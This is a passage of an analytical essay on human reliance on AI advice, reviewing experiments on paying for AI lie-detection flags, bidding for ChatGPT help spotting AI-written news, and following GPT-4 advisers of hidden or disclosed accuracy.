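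The judges had read that the tool was moderately better than the average human, and it was in fact far better. Yet by the end they rated it, on average, as about equal to the average human and to themselves. Combining these ratings with the judges' percentage estimates is risky, because a zero on one scale need not match any particular percentage on another. But if a typical judge expected the tool to be right about 60% of the time and thought she was equally accurate, she expected about 60% from herself too. Judges without a flag were right between 46% and 49% of the time, so she would have misjudged her own accuracy by more than the tool's.

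If that is right, it explains much of why two thirds of judges declined. Paying 5p makes sense only if a judge expects the tool to be at least ten percentage points more accurate than they are. Judges who thought that they and the tool were both 60% accurate had no reason to buy, and learning that the tool was 67% accurate would have raised its expected advantage to only seven points. Telling them how badly people do at this task would have raised it much more.

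### The answers came after the results

All of this depends on answers that judges gave rather late, after a screen had shown them their result and earnings.

By that point, a buyer in the Choice treatment had seen the flag and learned whether her own decision was right, so she could tell whether the flag was right too. About two in three flags were right, so most buyers had just seen the tool succeed, while non-buyers had never seen any of its predictions. That would make buyers rate the tool more highly than non-buyers even if the two groups had started with identical opinions. Non-buyers had also learned whether their own decisions were right, and the 47% who were right may have felt that they didn't need help.

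The Blocked treatment allows a partial check, because none of its 510 judges saw a flag. If the link between beliefs and asking is just as strong among them, the buyers' good experience can't be the cause. Von Schenk and colleagues pooled the two treatments, but they put their data online, so anyone could run the comparison. It would not rule out that people adjust their stated beliefs to fit their choices. People like to think their choices made sense, and someone who has just offered 5p for a flag has a motive to say the tool is good, whether or not the flag arrived.

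The answers were also unpaid, so judges had no financial reason to think hard about the tool's accuracy before moving the slider. Careless answers add noise, which weakens any correlation, so the true link between belief and buying could be stronger than the regressions suggest. The late timing probably has the opposite effect, making the link look too strong. The published figures are not enough to determine which distortion is larger.

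### Bidding for help against AI-written news

A better test would ask for beliefs first and then find out the most each person would pay. Fu and Hanaki (2025) did both in *Paying AI to Detect AI*, but for detecting AI-written text rather than lies. Their participants, 158 students at two Japanese universities, read 22 short news articles and estimated what percentage of each one an AI had written. Most of the articles began with text by a human journalist and continued with text from a language model. About half of the students read text from GPT-2, an old and clumsy model, and the rest read text from the much more fluent GPT-4o.

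Students estimated the share of AI text in each article twice. They gave a first estimate after reading the article for up to 30 seconds, and a final one after up to two more minutes with it, either alone or with help. Depending on the group, the help was a chat with ChatGPT (GPT-4o, instructed to assess the share of AI text) or with another student in the session.

Fu and Hanaki set the price of help with the bidding method described in the last section. Before the first 11 articles, and again before the last 11, each student stated the most they would pay for help with one article, up to 500 yen. The computer drew a new price between 1 and 500 yen for each article. If an odd number of students had bid enough to get help, it left one out so that the students who were chatting with each other could pair up. At the end, the computer picked one final estimate at random and paid the student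 up to 1,840 yen for it, minus the price of help if they had received it for that article.

Students bid an average of about 205 yen for help from ChatGPT and about 99 yen for help from a fellow student. The £0.05 experiment lacked a comparison like this because its judges could not choose a human adviser. The bids show no sign of algorithm aversion, but the result may not carry over to lie detection. The human helper was an ordinary student rather than an expert, ChatGPT might have seemed a natural authority on AI-written text, and estimating something about a news article doesn't involve accusing anyone. Still, the bids make it hard to believe that people are generally reluctant to pay for algorithms.

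### Expectations hardly moved the bids

Before the first bid, the students forecast their own accuracy, the other students' accuracy and ChatGPT's. They also said whether AI or humans would be better at the task, and guessed how much the others would bid. (Accuracy here is 100 minus the distance between the estimate and the truth, in percentage points.) Fu and Hanaki then tested these beliefs against the bids, with these results for the first bid:

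| Belief stated before bidding | Change in first bid (standard error) |
|---|---|
| Expects ChatGPT to be 10 points more accurate | +5 yen (5) |
| Favours the kind of help on offer by one step more (other kind better, unsure, this kind better) | −5 yen (11) |
| Overestimates own first estimates by 10 points more | −8 yen (5) |
| Expects others to bid 10 yen more | +7 yen (0.7) |

Expected accuracy does not predict payment here either. The figure in the table includes students who were bidding for a human helper and had no reason to care how good ChatGPT was. Among those bidding for ChatGPT, students who expected its accuracy to be ten points higher bid about 8 yen more. Allowing for sampling error, the difference is unlikely to exceed 20 yen.

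The 8 yen is small given how the students were paid. A final estimate that misses the truth by *d* percentage points earns 0.8 × (2,300 − 0.3 × *d*²) yen. The students' first estimates missed by roughly 30 points on average. If ChatGPT's answer misses by 20, adopting it is worth 0.24 × (30² − 20²), or 120 yen. A student who bid according to expected earnings would therefore bid around 120 yen more for each ten points, perhaps 15 times the 8 yen that the actual students added.

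Part of the shortfall may come from students who thought the task easy for everyone. They would expect both ChatGPT and themselves to do well, and so would see no need for help. Buying should therefore depend on the gap between the two forecasts. Fu and Hanaki collected both, but their regressions use them one at a time. The negative effect of overestimating oneself fits the idea that confident people pay less for help, but it is weak (p is about 0.09) and becomes indistinguishable from zero when they use the final estimates instead of the first ones.

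By far the best predictor of students' first bids was what they thought other people would bid. Without these guesses, the model explained about 20% of the variation in first bids, nearly all of it due to the kind of help on offer. With them, it explained 53%. Fu and Hanaki interpret this as a false-consensus effect, the tendency to assume that others are like oneself. For example, a student who already has 300 yen in mind guesses that everyone else will bid about 300. If they are right, the guess results from the student's own valuation and can't explain it. The students might also have been copying what they took to be the usual price, which would be sensible with an unfamiliar product. The data can't distinguish between the two explanations, but neither has much to do with how well the detector works.

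Students' bids also had no reliable link with how many days a week they used ChatGPT outside the laboratory or how risky they thought AI tools were. The wider literature that Fu and Hanaki review has more mixed findings. One survey found that satisfaction with ChatGPT was the main driver of people's willingness to pay for its premium version. Another, of students, found that the perceived quality of its answers was not clearly linked to willingness to pay for a subscription. Neither survey involved a real purchase.

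### The same question, before and after

Fu and Hanaki asked students twice whether AI or humans would be better, and the answers provide the most useful result for interpreting the £0.05 experiment. The answers students gave before the task did not predict their bids, but those they gave after all 22 articles were correlated with their second bid. Each step towards the kind of help on offer went with a bid about 34 yen higher (standard error 12), so students who ended up thinking ChatGPT better than humans had bid nearly 70 yen more for it, on average, than those who ended up thinking the opposite.

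Fu and Hanaki see this as learning. Halfway through, students saw how accurate they had been with and without help, and they could revise both their opinion and their bid. In support of this, students whose estimates had improved more with help than without it were more likely to raise their bids, though not by a larger amount. But students answered the final question after the second bid and another 11 articles, many with help they had paid for, so they may have formed that opinion after buying the help.

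Von Schenk and colleagues also asked all their questions at the end. In Osaka, opinions given after the purchase predicted a good deal, but those given before it predicted nothing. The links in the £0.05 experiment might also shrink or vanish if judges stated their beliefs before seeing the offer. This is only a suspicion, because the two experiments differ in many ways, but it would be inexpensive to test.

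The Osaka students' bids also did not track the detector's actual accuracy. When Fu and Hanaki tested GPT-4o separately, it did better than the students on articles extended by GPT-2 and worse on articles extended by GPT-4o. The students knew which model had extended the articles, yet they bid almost the same for ChatGPT's help in both cases (202 and 207 yen). They had underestimated its accuracy on the easier GPT-2 articles and overestimated it on the harder GPT-4o ones.

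On average the help was a bad buy. Access to ChatGPT did not make final estimates more accurate, so students mostly just lost the price. Fu and Hanaki put the average loss at 226 yen for the GPT-2 articles and 280 yen for the GPT-4o ones, compared with articles that the same students handled alone. Those figures are too high, because they charge each student the full bid, while the method charges only the random price, which is usually lower. With the expected price instead, which the researchers use as a check, the losses are 106 and 152 yen. That is still a clear loss, and students kept paying. Their average bid for ChatGPT was 229 yen in the second half, slightly more than in the first, although by the end they had become noticeably less convinced that AI was better than humans at the task. (Some of that disillusion may have set in only after the second bid.)

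### Sellers who lie on video

Unlike the Osaka experiment, *Lie Against AI* (Bershadskyy, Dinges and colleagues, 2025) involved lying, in a setting much closer to a real market. A seller and a buyer talk by video. Only the seller knows the colour of a card, which stands for the quality of a product, and the seller can gain by misreporting it. The buyer earns money by working out whether the seller is lying. The researchers trained a detector on 500 recordings of such conversations, which they have released as the *Buyer-Seller-Deception-Game dataset*. The detector looks for signs of lying in facial expressions, voice and head pose.

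Sellers lied, and buyers were not good at noticing. Bershadskyy and colleagues then studied whether buyers would invest in several mechanisms for revealing what the seller knew, including the detector. Few buyers used them. The researchers consider overconfidence and algorithm aversion as possible explanations.

The low demand for the mechanisms as a group fits overconfidence in spotting lies better than aversion to algorithms. Aversion to algorithms would put people off the detector but should leave them willing to pay for other ways of finding out the truth. Overconfidence would reduce demand for all the mechanisms, because people who are sure they can read a seller's face would see no need for help.

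Overconfidence would also explain the contrast between the other two experiments. The people who judged weekend plans seem to have thought they were about as accurate as the tool, though it was far more accurate, and two thirds of them wouldn't pay 5p for it. The Osaka students underestimated the accuracy of their own first estimates and bid too much for help that didn't benefit them. Three experiments with different tasks, prices and countries can't establish a rule, but they suggest that a seller who wants to know whether people will buy a lie detector should ask them how good they think they are at spotting lies before showing them the product.

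## Why buyers follow the tool and most others ignore it

Judges' opinions of the tool barely predicted who would buy a flag, but buying one strongly predicted following it. In the Choice treatment, the 160 judges who paid £0.05 for a flag followed 88.13% of them. In the Forced treatment, where all 510 judges got a flag without asking, they followed 57.06%.

Buyers follow the tool more often than other recipients do, mainly after lie flags. After a lie flag, 84.91% of buyers accused the author, compared with 40.18% of judges who received the prediction without asking for it. After a truth flag, 5.56% of buyers and 13.04% of the other judges made an accusation.

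### How many minds a flag changed

Some of this compliance is coincidental. Baseline judges, who never saw the tool's predictions, accused only 19.22% of authors. If their accusations were unrelated to what the tool predicted, their judgments would still have matched about 41% of its predictions.

A more informative measure is an estimate of the share of judges a flag persuaded, out of those who would otherwise have decided the other way. Without a flag, about 81% of judges believed the author. When judges got a lie flag they hadn't asked for, 60% did, so the flag persuaded about a quarter of those who would otherwise have believed the author. Buyers should be compared with people in the Blocked treatment who asked for a flag but didn't get one.

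| | Accused without a flag | Accused after a lie flag | Accused after a truth flag | Persuaded by a lie flag | Persuaded by a truth flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unasked recipients (Forced) | 19.22% | 40.18% | 13.04% | 26% | 32% |
| Buyers (Choice) | 28.05% | 84.91% | 5.56% | 79% | 80% |

(The last two columns are rough, since they assume that judges would have been equally suspicious of the statements behind both kinds of flag.)

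Truth flags and lie flags were about equally persuasive to people who would otherwise have judged differently, and both were far more persuasive to buyers than to others. Compliance in the Forced treatment was 87% after truth flags and 40% after lie flags, but most judges were going to believe the author anyway. The raw rates therefore don't establish what Von Schenk and colleagues conclude from that treatment, that people follow the tool more readily when doing so does not require an accusation.

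Buyers accused 58.13% of authors because the tool gave them so many lie flags and they believed them. They may also have been more inclined to accuse, but that would not explain most of their accusations. In Blocked, people who asked for a flag accused 28.05% of authors and people who did not ask accused 20.81%. The difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.07), though with groups this small the true gap could be as large as 15 points.

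### The same third of judges

The gap in compliance could be due to *selection*, meaning that the people who buy flags would follow them anyway. If so, only followers get flags in Choice, while everyone gets them in Forced, including the two thirds of judges who don't want them.

The account makes a prediction that the published figures can test. Suppose that 31.4% of the Forced judges would have bought a flag, and that after a free lie flag they accused as often as the real buyers did. The accusation rate *x* among everyone else then has to satisfy

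0.314 × 84.91% + 0.686 × *x* = 40.18%

which gives *x* = 19.7%. Non-buyers in Choice, who saw no flag at all, accused 19.71% of authors. The same sum for truth flags gives about 16.5%. So if selection is the whole story, two thirds of judges behaved almost as if the flag had not been on the screen.

Von Schenk and colleagues did a similar calculation and concluded that people who would not have asked for a flag ignored it completely, which slightly overstates the result. Allowing for sampling error, those judges' accusation rate after a lie flag could be anywhere from about 11% to 29%, so the near-perfect match is partly luck. A lie flag may have made them up to 15 percentage points more likely to accuse than a truth flag did.

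Selection may reflect how hard a statement was to judge rather than a fixed tendency to follow advice. Judges who were unsure about their statement had the most reason to buy, and they had no firm opinion of their own to weigh against a flag. With an easier statement, the same person might not have bought the prediction and might have ignored a free flag.

A buyer who only wants to earn more should always follow the flag. She has no reason to pay for it if she would make the same decision either way, so she must be planning to accuse after "lie" and believe after "truth". By that standard, 88% compliance is a bit low. Nineteen buyers went against the flag they had paid for, 16 of them after a lie flag. They may have been curious, or may have found accusing someone harder than they had expected.

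### Or does paying create commitment?

The calculation assumes that buyers would have followed a free flag just as faithfully, though von Schenk and colleagues themselves raise the possibility that people follow free advice less. If paying made the buyers more compliant, fewer of them would have followed a free flag, and the other judges in Forced must have followed more of theirs. The observed 40.18% is compatible with all of these combinations:

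| Role of payment | Would-be buyers who accuse after a free lie flag | Everyone else who accuses after one |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.91% | 19.7% |
| Some | 60% | 31.1% |
| Explains the whole gap | 40.18% | 40.18% |

We can't tell from Forced which row is right, because nobody asked the judges there whether they would have bought a flag. In Blocked, we know who wanted a flag, but none of them saw one. In Choice, everyone who saw a flag had wanted it and paid for it.

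The idea that payment creates commitment comes from research on the *sunk-cost effect*, the tendency to make more use of something because one has already spent money on it. The best-known test with advice is by Gino (2008), in *Do we listen to advice just because we paid for it?* Students guessed the dates of events in US history, then guessed again after seeing another participant's answer. The weight they gave the advice was

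|final guess − first guess| / |advice − first guess|

so a student who first said 1960, saw 1980 and settled on 1970 gave it a weight of 0.5. The advisers knew no more than the students did, and the students knew this.

In Gino's first study, 73 students could choose whether to get advice, which was free for one set of 15 questions and cost $4 for another. The average weight was 0.46 for free advice and 0.72 for paid advice. The 41 students who bought advice gave free advice a weight of only about 0.41, so they were not unusually receptive to advice in general. In a second study, 88 people had to receive advice and pay $4 for some of it. They gave free advice a weight of 0.42 and paid advice 0.62.

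The third study comes closest to making the comparison that the £0.05 experiment lacks. Participants first said whether they wanted advice, knowing that a coin toss would then decide whether they paid for it. Everyone who got advice, paid or free, had therefore asked for it. When the possible price was $1, people who paid gave the advice a weight of 0.51, compared with 0.38 for those who got it free. When it was $2, the weights were 0.65 and 0.47. Each group had only 13 to 23 people.

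Gino's data may also be unreliable. According to GBH News' *In extremely rare move Harvard revokes tenure and cuts ties* (2025), a Harvard investigation concluded that she had manipulated data in at least four studies, and the university revoked her tenure in May 2025. Gino denies any misconduct, and the 2008 paper is not known to be among them. Many Co-Authors' *Living #136*, the paper's entry in a public audit of her work, contains no statement from her about it. It seems best to rely on the paper only for findings that other researchers have also reported.

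In the experiment in *Information at a Cost* (Robalo and Sayag, 2012), 166 participants chose a number between 0 and 100. The best choice was 20 if a hidden state was "Left" and 80 if it was "Right", and Right had a 60% chance. Drawing a ball from an urn gave a clue, because black balls were more common under Right. Some participants could draw for free, some could pay to draw, and some had to pay whether they wanted the ball or not.

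| | Average choice after a black ball | After a white ball | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 66.8 | 41.8 | 25.0 |
| Bought | 71.2 | 38.0 | 33.2 |
| Compulsory payment | 71.4 | 35.3 | 36.1 |
| Ideal | 74 | 44 | 30 |

A compulsory price influenced people at least as much as a price they had chosen to pay, which selection can't explain. But paying didn't consistently improve their choices, which moved closer to the ideal after a black ball and further from it after a white one. In the published version, *Paying is believing*, Robalo and Sayag (2018) suggest that payment intensifies the tendency to lean too heavily towards whichever possibility a clue most resembles.

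Outside the laboratory, the evidence for commitment is weaker. Ashraf, Berry and Shapiro (2010), in *Can Higher Prices Stimulate Product Use?*, sold a water purifier door to door in Zambia. According to a summary of the same name by Innovations for Poverty Action, a research organisation, they offered it to about 1,260 households at random prices, then gave those who agreed to buy an unexpected random discount, so households that had agreed to the same price could pay different amounts. Households willing to pay more used the purifier more, which is selection, but the amount they actually paid had no consistent effect on use. The comparison with the lie detector is limited because a purifier is not advice, and because households had weeks to forget the price while the judges had only seconds.

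Sunk costs can also lead people to ignore advice. In *When Good Advice is Ignored*, Ronayne and Sgroi (2018) found that about a quarter of their 1,500 participants ignored advice that would have improved their chance of a bonus. People prone to the sunk-cost fallacy were less likely to take good advice, perhaps because they had already invested in their own answers. Participants also followed good advice less often when the adviser was relatively well paid.

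None of these experiments asked people to harm someone by acting on what they had bought. Hamzagic, Derksen and colleagues (2020) found in one experiment that the sunk-cost effect was smaller when carrying on would harm others, but they did not find this in their next experiment. So it is unclear whether judges who have paid for a prediction feel the usual pressure to follow it when it labels a statement a lie.

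### Mostly selection, probably

These effects give a rough idea of how much commitment could explain. In Gino's studies and in Robalo and Sayag's, payment increased people's reliance on information by between a third and a little over a half. To explain the whole difference between buyers and people who received predictions without asking for them, payment would have to make flags two and a half to three times as persuasive. The payment here was also only 5p, a tenth of the judge's possible bonus, whereas the $4 in Gino's studies was two thirds of what a student could earn on the questions it covered.

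If paying 5p made a flag 45% more persuasive, would-be buyers would accuse about 67% of the time after a free lie flag, and everyone else about 28% of the time. Selection would still explain most of the difference between buyers and everyone else, but the tool would have a small influence on the other judges, who would accuse perhaps eight percentage points more often than without a flag. This seems more plausible than either extreme, although the comparison is loose because the experiments measure reliance in different ways.

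A better design would use Gino's coin toss or the surprise discount from Zambia. Judges would decide whether to buy a flag for 5p, and the computer would refund half of the buyers before showing them the flag. Any difference in compliance between buyers who paid and buyers who got a refund would be due to payment. Some of the judges who declined would get a free flag, and comparing them with the refunded buyers would measure selection. If payment has the effect assumed above, about 900 judges would be enough to detect it, fewer than were in Blocked and Choice together.

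The bidding method in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* could reveal more, since two judges who both bid 10p for a flag might pay 2p and 9p. Comparing them would show whether the price matters among people who wanted the flag equally. Neither design would show whether simply asking for advice makes people feel bound by it.

Higher stakes might widen the gap between people who ask for advice and people who get it without asking. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* includes a study with 853 participants in which the researchers showed AI advice automatically. Participants who saw the advice were right more often, and withheld judgement more often, when money depended on their answers. This suggests incentives made them less willing to accept advice just because they were shown it.

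### When ignoring a lie flag makes sense

A judge who ignores a lie flag may believe it and still not want to accuse anyone. The judges stood to earn only £0.50, and von Schenk and colleagues had warned them that any accusation would cost the author £2.

Suppose that the judge values a pound of the author's money at *a* times a pound of her own. If *a* is 0.1, for example, she would give up 10p to save the author £1. Let *q* be the probability that the statement is a lie. Accusing is worth 0.50 × *q* − 2*a* to her, and believing is worth 0.50 × (1 − *q*). Accusing is therefore the better choice only if

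*q* > 0.5 + 2*a*

A judge who doesn't care about the author should accuse whenever a lie is more likely than not. If *a* is 0.1, she needs to be 70% sure, and if *a* is 0.25 or higher, she should never accuse, even when she is certain the author lied.

The tool's lie flags were right 63.19% of the time. If a judge has no opinion of her own about the statement, a lie flag justifies an accusation only if *a* is below (0.6319 − 0.5) / 2, or about 0.066. Such a judge should therefore ignore the flag if she would give up 7p to save a stranger £1.

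Most judges have an opinion, and it matters a lot. The tool flagged 81% of lies and 47% of true statements as lies, so a flag multiplies the odds that a statement is a lie by 1.72.

| Judge's suspicion before the flag | After a lie flag | Accusing is worthwhile if *a* is below |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 42% | Never worthwhile |
| 40% | 53% | 0.017 |
| 50% | 63% | 0.066 |
| 60% | 72% | 0.110 |
| 70% | 80% | 0.150 |

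If a judge finds a statement slightly more believable than not, and values a pound for its author as much as 2p for themselves, they have no reason to accuse the author of lying after the tool flags the statement as a lie.

A reader must care even less about the author to buy a flag than to follow one. If she has no opinion about the statement, buying a flag earns her an expected 3.4p and costs the author an expected £1.28, so it stops being worthwhile once *a* reaches 3.4/128, or about 0.027. If *a* is between 0.027 and 0.066, she would follow a free flag but not pay for one. Above 0.066, she would ignore a lie flag even if she knew exactly how accurate the tool was.

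The judges' estimates may lower these limits further. On average, they put false accusations at about 44%. If they meant the share of lie flags that are wrong, they thought a lie flag was right about 56% of the time and should have ignored it once *a* passed 0.03.

Judges may have cared only about hurting honest authors and thought that liars deserved to lose the money. The loss then counts only when the accusation is false, and a lie flag justifies an accusation as long as *a* is below about 0.18. That limit is higher, but many people would give up 18p to spare an innocent stranger the loss of £1.

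A judge can therefore have a perfectly calibrated belief about the tool and still reject most of its lie flags. She would be underrelying, but better information about the tool would not change what she does. Something similar may happen with other decisions about someone else's money. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, had participants discuss a real donation with a chatbot, with another person or with nobody. Participants rated the chatbots as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but donations did not differ between the groups. (How much to give is partly a question of values, so an adviser's accuracy matters less there than in judging lies.)

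Concern for authors can't be the whole explanation, because it gives no reason to ignore a truth flag: believing the author doesn't hurt the author. Going by the Baseline rate, about 35 of the 184 Forced judges who received a truth flag would have made an accusation without it, and 24 still made one. A truth flag should stop anyone who was less than 73% sure of a lie beforehand, and an even larger share of people who care about the author. It seems unlikely that so many of the accusers were that sure, so some were probably ignoring the tool.

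### Guilt and blame

Judges' answers about guilt had no measurable link with whether they bought predictions. This is evidence against concern for authors as a reason not to buy, but it is weaker than it might seem. Concern worth less than 3p in the pound is enough to make buying not worthwhile, so a judge who feels moderately guilty and one who feels terrible should both decline. Only judges who feel almost no guilt should buy, and the guilt scale may not identify them well.

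Guilt could also make some people avoid accusations and others look for a machine to share the responsibility, and the two effects could cancel out. The published regressions concern buying, not what people did with a flag. The 326 Forced judges who received a lie flag would be a better group to study, since all of them had to choose between following the flag and protecting the author's £2. If guilt matters, those who felt more of it should have accused less.

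The blame-shifting that von Schenk and colleagues propose could also help explain why buyers accused so often. The Blocked treatment can't show whether it does, because buyers who didn't receive the prediction would hold back from accusing whether they had wanted it as an excuse or as information.

Buyers followed truth flags and lie flags at almost the same rate, and only three of the 54 buyers who received a truth flag accused the author anyway. People would behave this way if they mainly wanted to know whether the statement was true. Someone who wanted cover for an accusation would be expected to follow a lie flag but often override a truth flag, which provides no cover. Responses to truth flags therefore reveal more about buyers' motives than responses to lie flags.

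On the other hand, the judges had very little blame to shift, because they were anonymous and would never meet the author. A manager who accuses an employee, or an insurer who rejects a claim, has to face the person afterwards and would gain much more from being able to blame a machine. An experiment could recreate some of that pressure by telling authors who had accused them, and telling only half of them what the tool had predicted. If judges use the tool to deflect blame, they should accuse more often after a lie flag when they know that the author will see the flag too.

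## What people expect of a tool whose accuracy is hidden

The tool in the £0.05 experiment was right about two thirds of the time for everyone who used it, so that experiment can't show whether people would have noticed a much less accurate tool. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, Bhattacharya, Dugar, Hazra and Majumder gave people free advice from an AI that was right 20%, 40% or 60% of the time, and told only about half of them how accurate it was.

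### One honest contestant in three

The lies came from *To Tell the Truth*, an American television game show that began in 1956. Three contestants all claimed to be the same person, and a panel of four questioned them to identify the real one, who had to answer truthfully. The other two could lie. The contestants shared $250 for each panellist who guessed wrong, so each received $333 if they fooled the whole panel, or about $3,500 in 2024 money.

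In one episode, all three contestants claimed to be William Hackett, an army captain who had climbed the highest peaks of five continents. When the panel asked how high Mount Whitney is, one answered 20,000 feet, another 14,400 and the third 14,496. The mountain is about 14,500 feet high, so the first looks like an impostor. A reader has to choose between the other two from the rest of their answers.

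The 545 participants, all from the US, each read five transcripts like this. For each one, they picked a contestant and rated their confidence from 0 to 100%. They learned only later that an AI had read the same transcripts. The screen then showed the AI's guess beside their own, and they chose which one to submit. A correct final guess on one randomly chosen transcript earned $3.

Everyone had committed to an answer first, so the researchers could see directly when the AI changed someone's mind. The £0.05 experiment could only estimate this by comparing groups. The researchers counted a *switch* whenever a participant's own guess differed from the AI's and the participant submitted the AI's instead.

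### Three advisers made from one model

All the guesses came from GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. GPT-4 picked the right contestant in 74 of 132 transcripts, or 56%, compared with 33% for random guessing. To make a 20% "adviser", the researchers drew one transcript that GPT-4 got right and four that it got wrong. The 40% adviser had two right and three wrong, and the 60% adviser had three right and two wrong. *To Tell The Truth* (2023), a companion paper by Hazra and Majumder, describes how language models handle the show.

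The advisers therefore differ only in their transcripts, which were not equally hard. On their own, participants correctly judged 28% of the 20% adviser's transcripts, 41% of the 40% adviser's and 37% of the 60% adviser's, so comparing one adviser with another is risky. Comparing people who knew an adviser's accuracy with people who didn't is much safer, since both groups read the same five transcripts.

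### Much the same expectation for every adviser

At the end, participants estimated how many of the AI's five guesses had been right. Among those who didn't know its accuracy, the median answer was three, whether the AI was 20%, 40% or 60% accurate. The average estimates were 54%, 56% and 58% respectively, so on average people overestimated the least accurate AI by 34 percentage points and came within 2 points for the most accurate one.

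It may seem odd that they could look at five guesses, four of them wrong, and suspect so little. But the only thing they had to check the AI against was their own answers, which were mostly wrong too. Suppose that the AI's mistakes are unrelated to the participant's. They agree when both are right, and also in half the cases where both are wrong, since there are only two wrong contestants to choose from. For the 20% adviser that gives

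0.28 × 0.20 + ½ × 0.72 × 0.80 ≈ 34%

and for the 60% adviser

0.37 × 0.60 + ½ × 0.63 × 0.40 ≈ 35%.

A participant would find that either adviser agreed with them about a third of the time, and would learn almost nothing from it.

People who didn't know their adviser's accuracy had similar expectations of every adviser, so they switched to the adviser's answer about equally often whichever one they had. People who knew the accuracy switched less often to the answers of the two weaker advisers.

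| Adviser | Accuracy | Right before advice | Switched | Right after advice | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Hidden | 30.1% | 21.5% | 25.5% | −4.6 |
| 20% | Disclosed | 25.5% | 13.6% | 25.1% | −0.4 |
| 40% | Hidden | 39.8% | 24.3% | 37.5% | −2.2 |
| 40% | Disclosed | 41.8% | 17.1% | 44.0% | +2.2 |
| 60% | Hidden | 37.4% | 24.9% | 47.9% | +10.4 |
| 60% | Disclosed | 36.2% | 22.9% | 46.2% | +10.0 |

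(The text of the paper describes the −0.4 as a small gain, but its own accuracy figures show a small loss.)

The switching rates are shares of all transcripts, including those where the participant already agreed with the AI and so couldn't switch. If the two disagreed on about two thirds of transcripts, as in the calculations above, participants who didn't know the AI's accuracy switched to its prediction in slightly more than a third of disagreements.

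### Did expectations drive the switching?

In the groups where the AI's accuracy was hidden, people who expected it to be more accurate were more likely to switch. Each additional correct guess they expected out of five was associated with a 4.4 percentage point higher chance of switching, after controlling for their confidence in their own guess and how hard the transcript seemed. In the £0.05 experiment, however, expected accuracy did not predict buying.

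But participants answered the question after they finished switching, so they may have adjusted their answers to match their choices, as the judges in that experiment may also have done.

Disclosure offers a better test because the researchers assigned it at random. If expectations drive switching, telling people that the figure is 20%, when they would otherwise expect 54%, should reduce switching by about 7.5 points. This is the drop the correlation implies for 1.7 fewer correct guesses, at 4.4 points each.

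| Adviser | Average expectation when hidden | Change in switching implied by the correlation | Actual change after disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 54% | −7.4 points | −7.9 points |
| 40% | 56% | −3.6 points | −7.2 points |
| 60% | 58% | +0.5 points | −2.0 points |

The match is close for the 20% adviser, but for the 40% adviser the drop is twice as large as it should be, though the estimates are imprecise enough that this could be chance. I would not rely on the exact numbers, but the direction and rough size are what one would expect if beliefs about the tool affect whether people follow it.

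### What disclosure saved

The researchers conclude that hiding the 20% adviser's accuracy lowered people's own accuracy by almost five percentage points, and that disclosure prevented the loss. The fall in switching is well supported, even when the analysis allows for each person making five related decisions. The benefit to accuracy is much less certain. Both groups ended with nearly the same accuracy, 25.5% and 25.1%. The informed group lost less mainly because it started lower, and that initial difference must be due to chance, since neither group had yet heard of the AI.

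By a rough calculation, disclosure saved about one correct answer per hundred transcripts, rather than four. Someone who always followed the adviser that was right 20% of the time would switch answers on about 66 transcripts in a hundred, and their accuracy would fall from 28% to 20%. That is a loss of about one correct answer for every eight switches, and disclosure prevented eight switches per hundred transcripts.

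The 40% adviser was about as accurate as the participants, so switching should have made no difference on average. Informed participants still switched less, probably because 40% seemed low compared with how accurate they thought they were.

This disclosure was also unusually informative, because participants learned how many of *these five* guesses were right, which no seller could know in advance. A seller would have to quote a test result, and GPT-4's accuracy on all 132 transcripts was 56%. Uninformed participants expected the same figure on average, across the three advisers. Their estimate was right for the AI overall but wrong for the transcripts the researchers had picked. An honest seller's figure would therefore have told people with the 20% adviser nothing new, and they would presumably have gone on switching as before.

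The match may be partly a coincidence, because someone with no idea how good the AI was could easily have picked two or three out of five, the middle answers. The judges of weekend plans also seem to have expected their tool to be right about 60% of the time, although a random guess would have been right half the time in their task and is right only a third of the time in this one. If people say "60%" in both cases, they may mean little more than "fairly good".

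The researchers warn that someone who wants to spread lies could deliberately offer people a bad tool. If it were always wrong and people switched to its answer on 24% of transcripts, the average for the hidden groups, their accuracy would fall by about 12 points, from roughly 35% to 23%. The damage would be serious but limited, because people mostly keep their own answers. A tool that was usually right and failed only on chosen topics would be harder to catch, because its overall accuracy would look respectable even if it were disclosed.

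### Good advice left unused

Participants also lost accuracy by keeping their own answers. Anyone who always followed the 60% adviser would have scored 60%, but participants scored 48% when its accuracy was hidden and 46% when they knew it, a loss of 12 to 14 correct answers per hundred. This underreliance reduced accuracy far more than overreliance on the 20% adviser did, and disclosing the adviser's accuracy did not reduce the underreliance.

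The most likely reason is that participants greatly overestimated their own accuracy. Across the whole experiment, their confidence in their guesses averaged 62%, but they were right 35% of the time. Like the judges of weekend plans, they seem to have thought they were about as accurate as the tool and had little to gain from it.

Participants had a financial reason to be realistic. If *c* is the stated confidence as a fraction, a participant earned about 1 − (1 − *c*)² dollars when her guess was right and 1 − *c*² dollars when it was wrong. Under this rule, honest reporting earns the most on average. Someone who is right 35% of the time would earn an average of about 70 cents by always reporting 62%, 77 cents by reporting 35%, and 75 cents by leaving the slider at its starting point of 50%.

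Participants also guessed which quarter of the group they were in, with 1 for the top and 4 for the bottom. Their answers averaged about 2.1, when the true average has to be about 2.5. So they thought they were slightly better than others, but most of their overconfidence seems to have come from believing that people in general could do the task.

Overconfidence doesn't account for everything, however. Suppose that a participant gives her own choice a probability of *c* and splits the rest evenly between the other two contestants. The AI is right with probability *p*, and its errors are spread evenly too. If it names a different contestant, the odds in favour of its choice over hers are

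*p*(1 − *c*) : (1 − *p*)*c*

which favours the AI whenever *p* is greater than *c*. She should switch if the AI's accuracy is higher than her confidence in her own guess.

Among participants who knew their AI adviser was 60% accurate, median confidence was 56.5%, so they were less than 60% sure on more than half of the transcripts. Going by their stated confidence, they should have switched to the AI's answer in at least half of disagreements, or about a third of all transcripts, but they switched on 23% of transcripts. Overconfidence can therefore explain up to about three quarters of the switches they missed. The rest may come from attachment to the answer they had already given, or from a dislike of taking the AI's.

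The same rule exposes a mistake in the other direction. With three contestants to choose from, the likeliest one always has at least a one-in-three chance, so nobody who had picked that contestant should have switched to an adviser that they knew was right one time in five. Yet people did so on 14% of transcripts. (The best use of such an adviser is to rule out its choice, since the other two contestants then have a 40% chance each. But participants could submit only their own guess or the AI's.)

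### Asking first changes what people do

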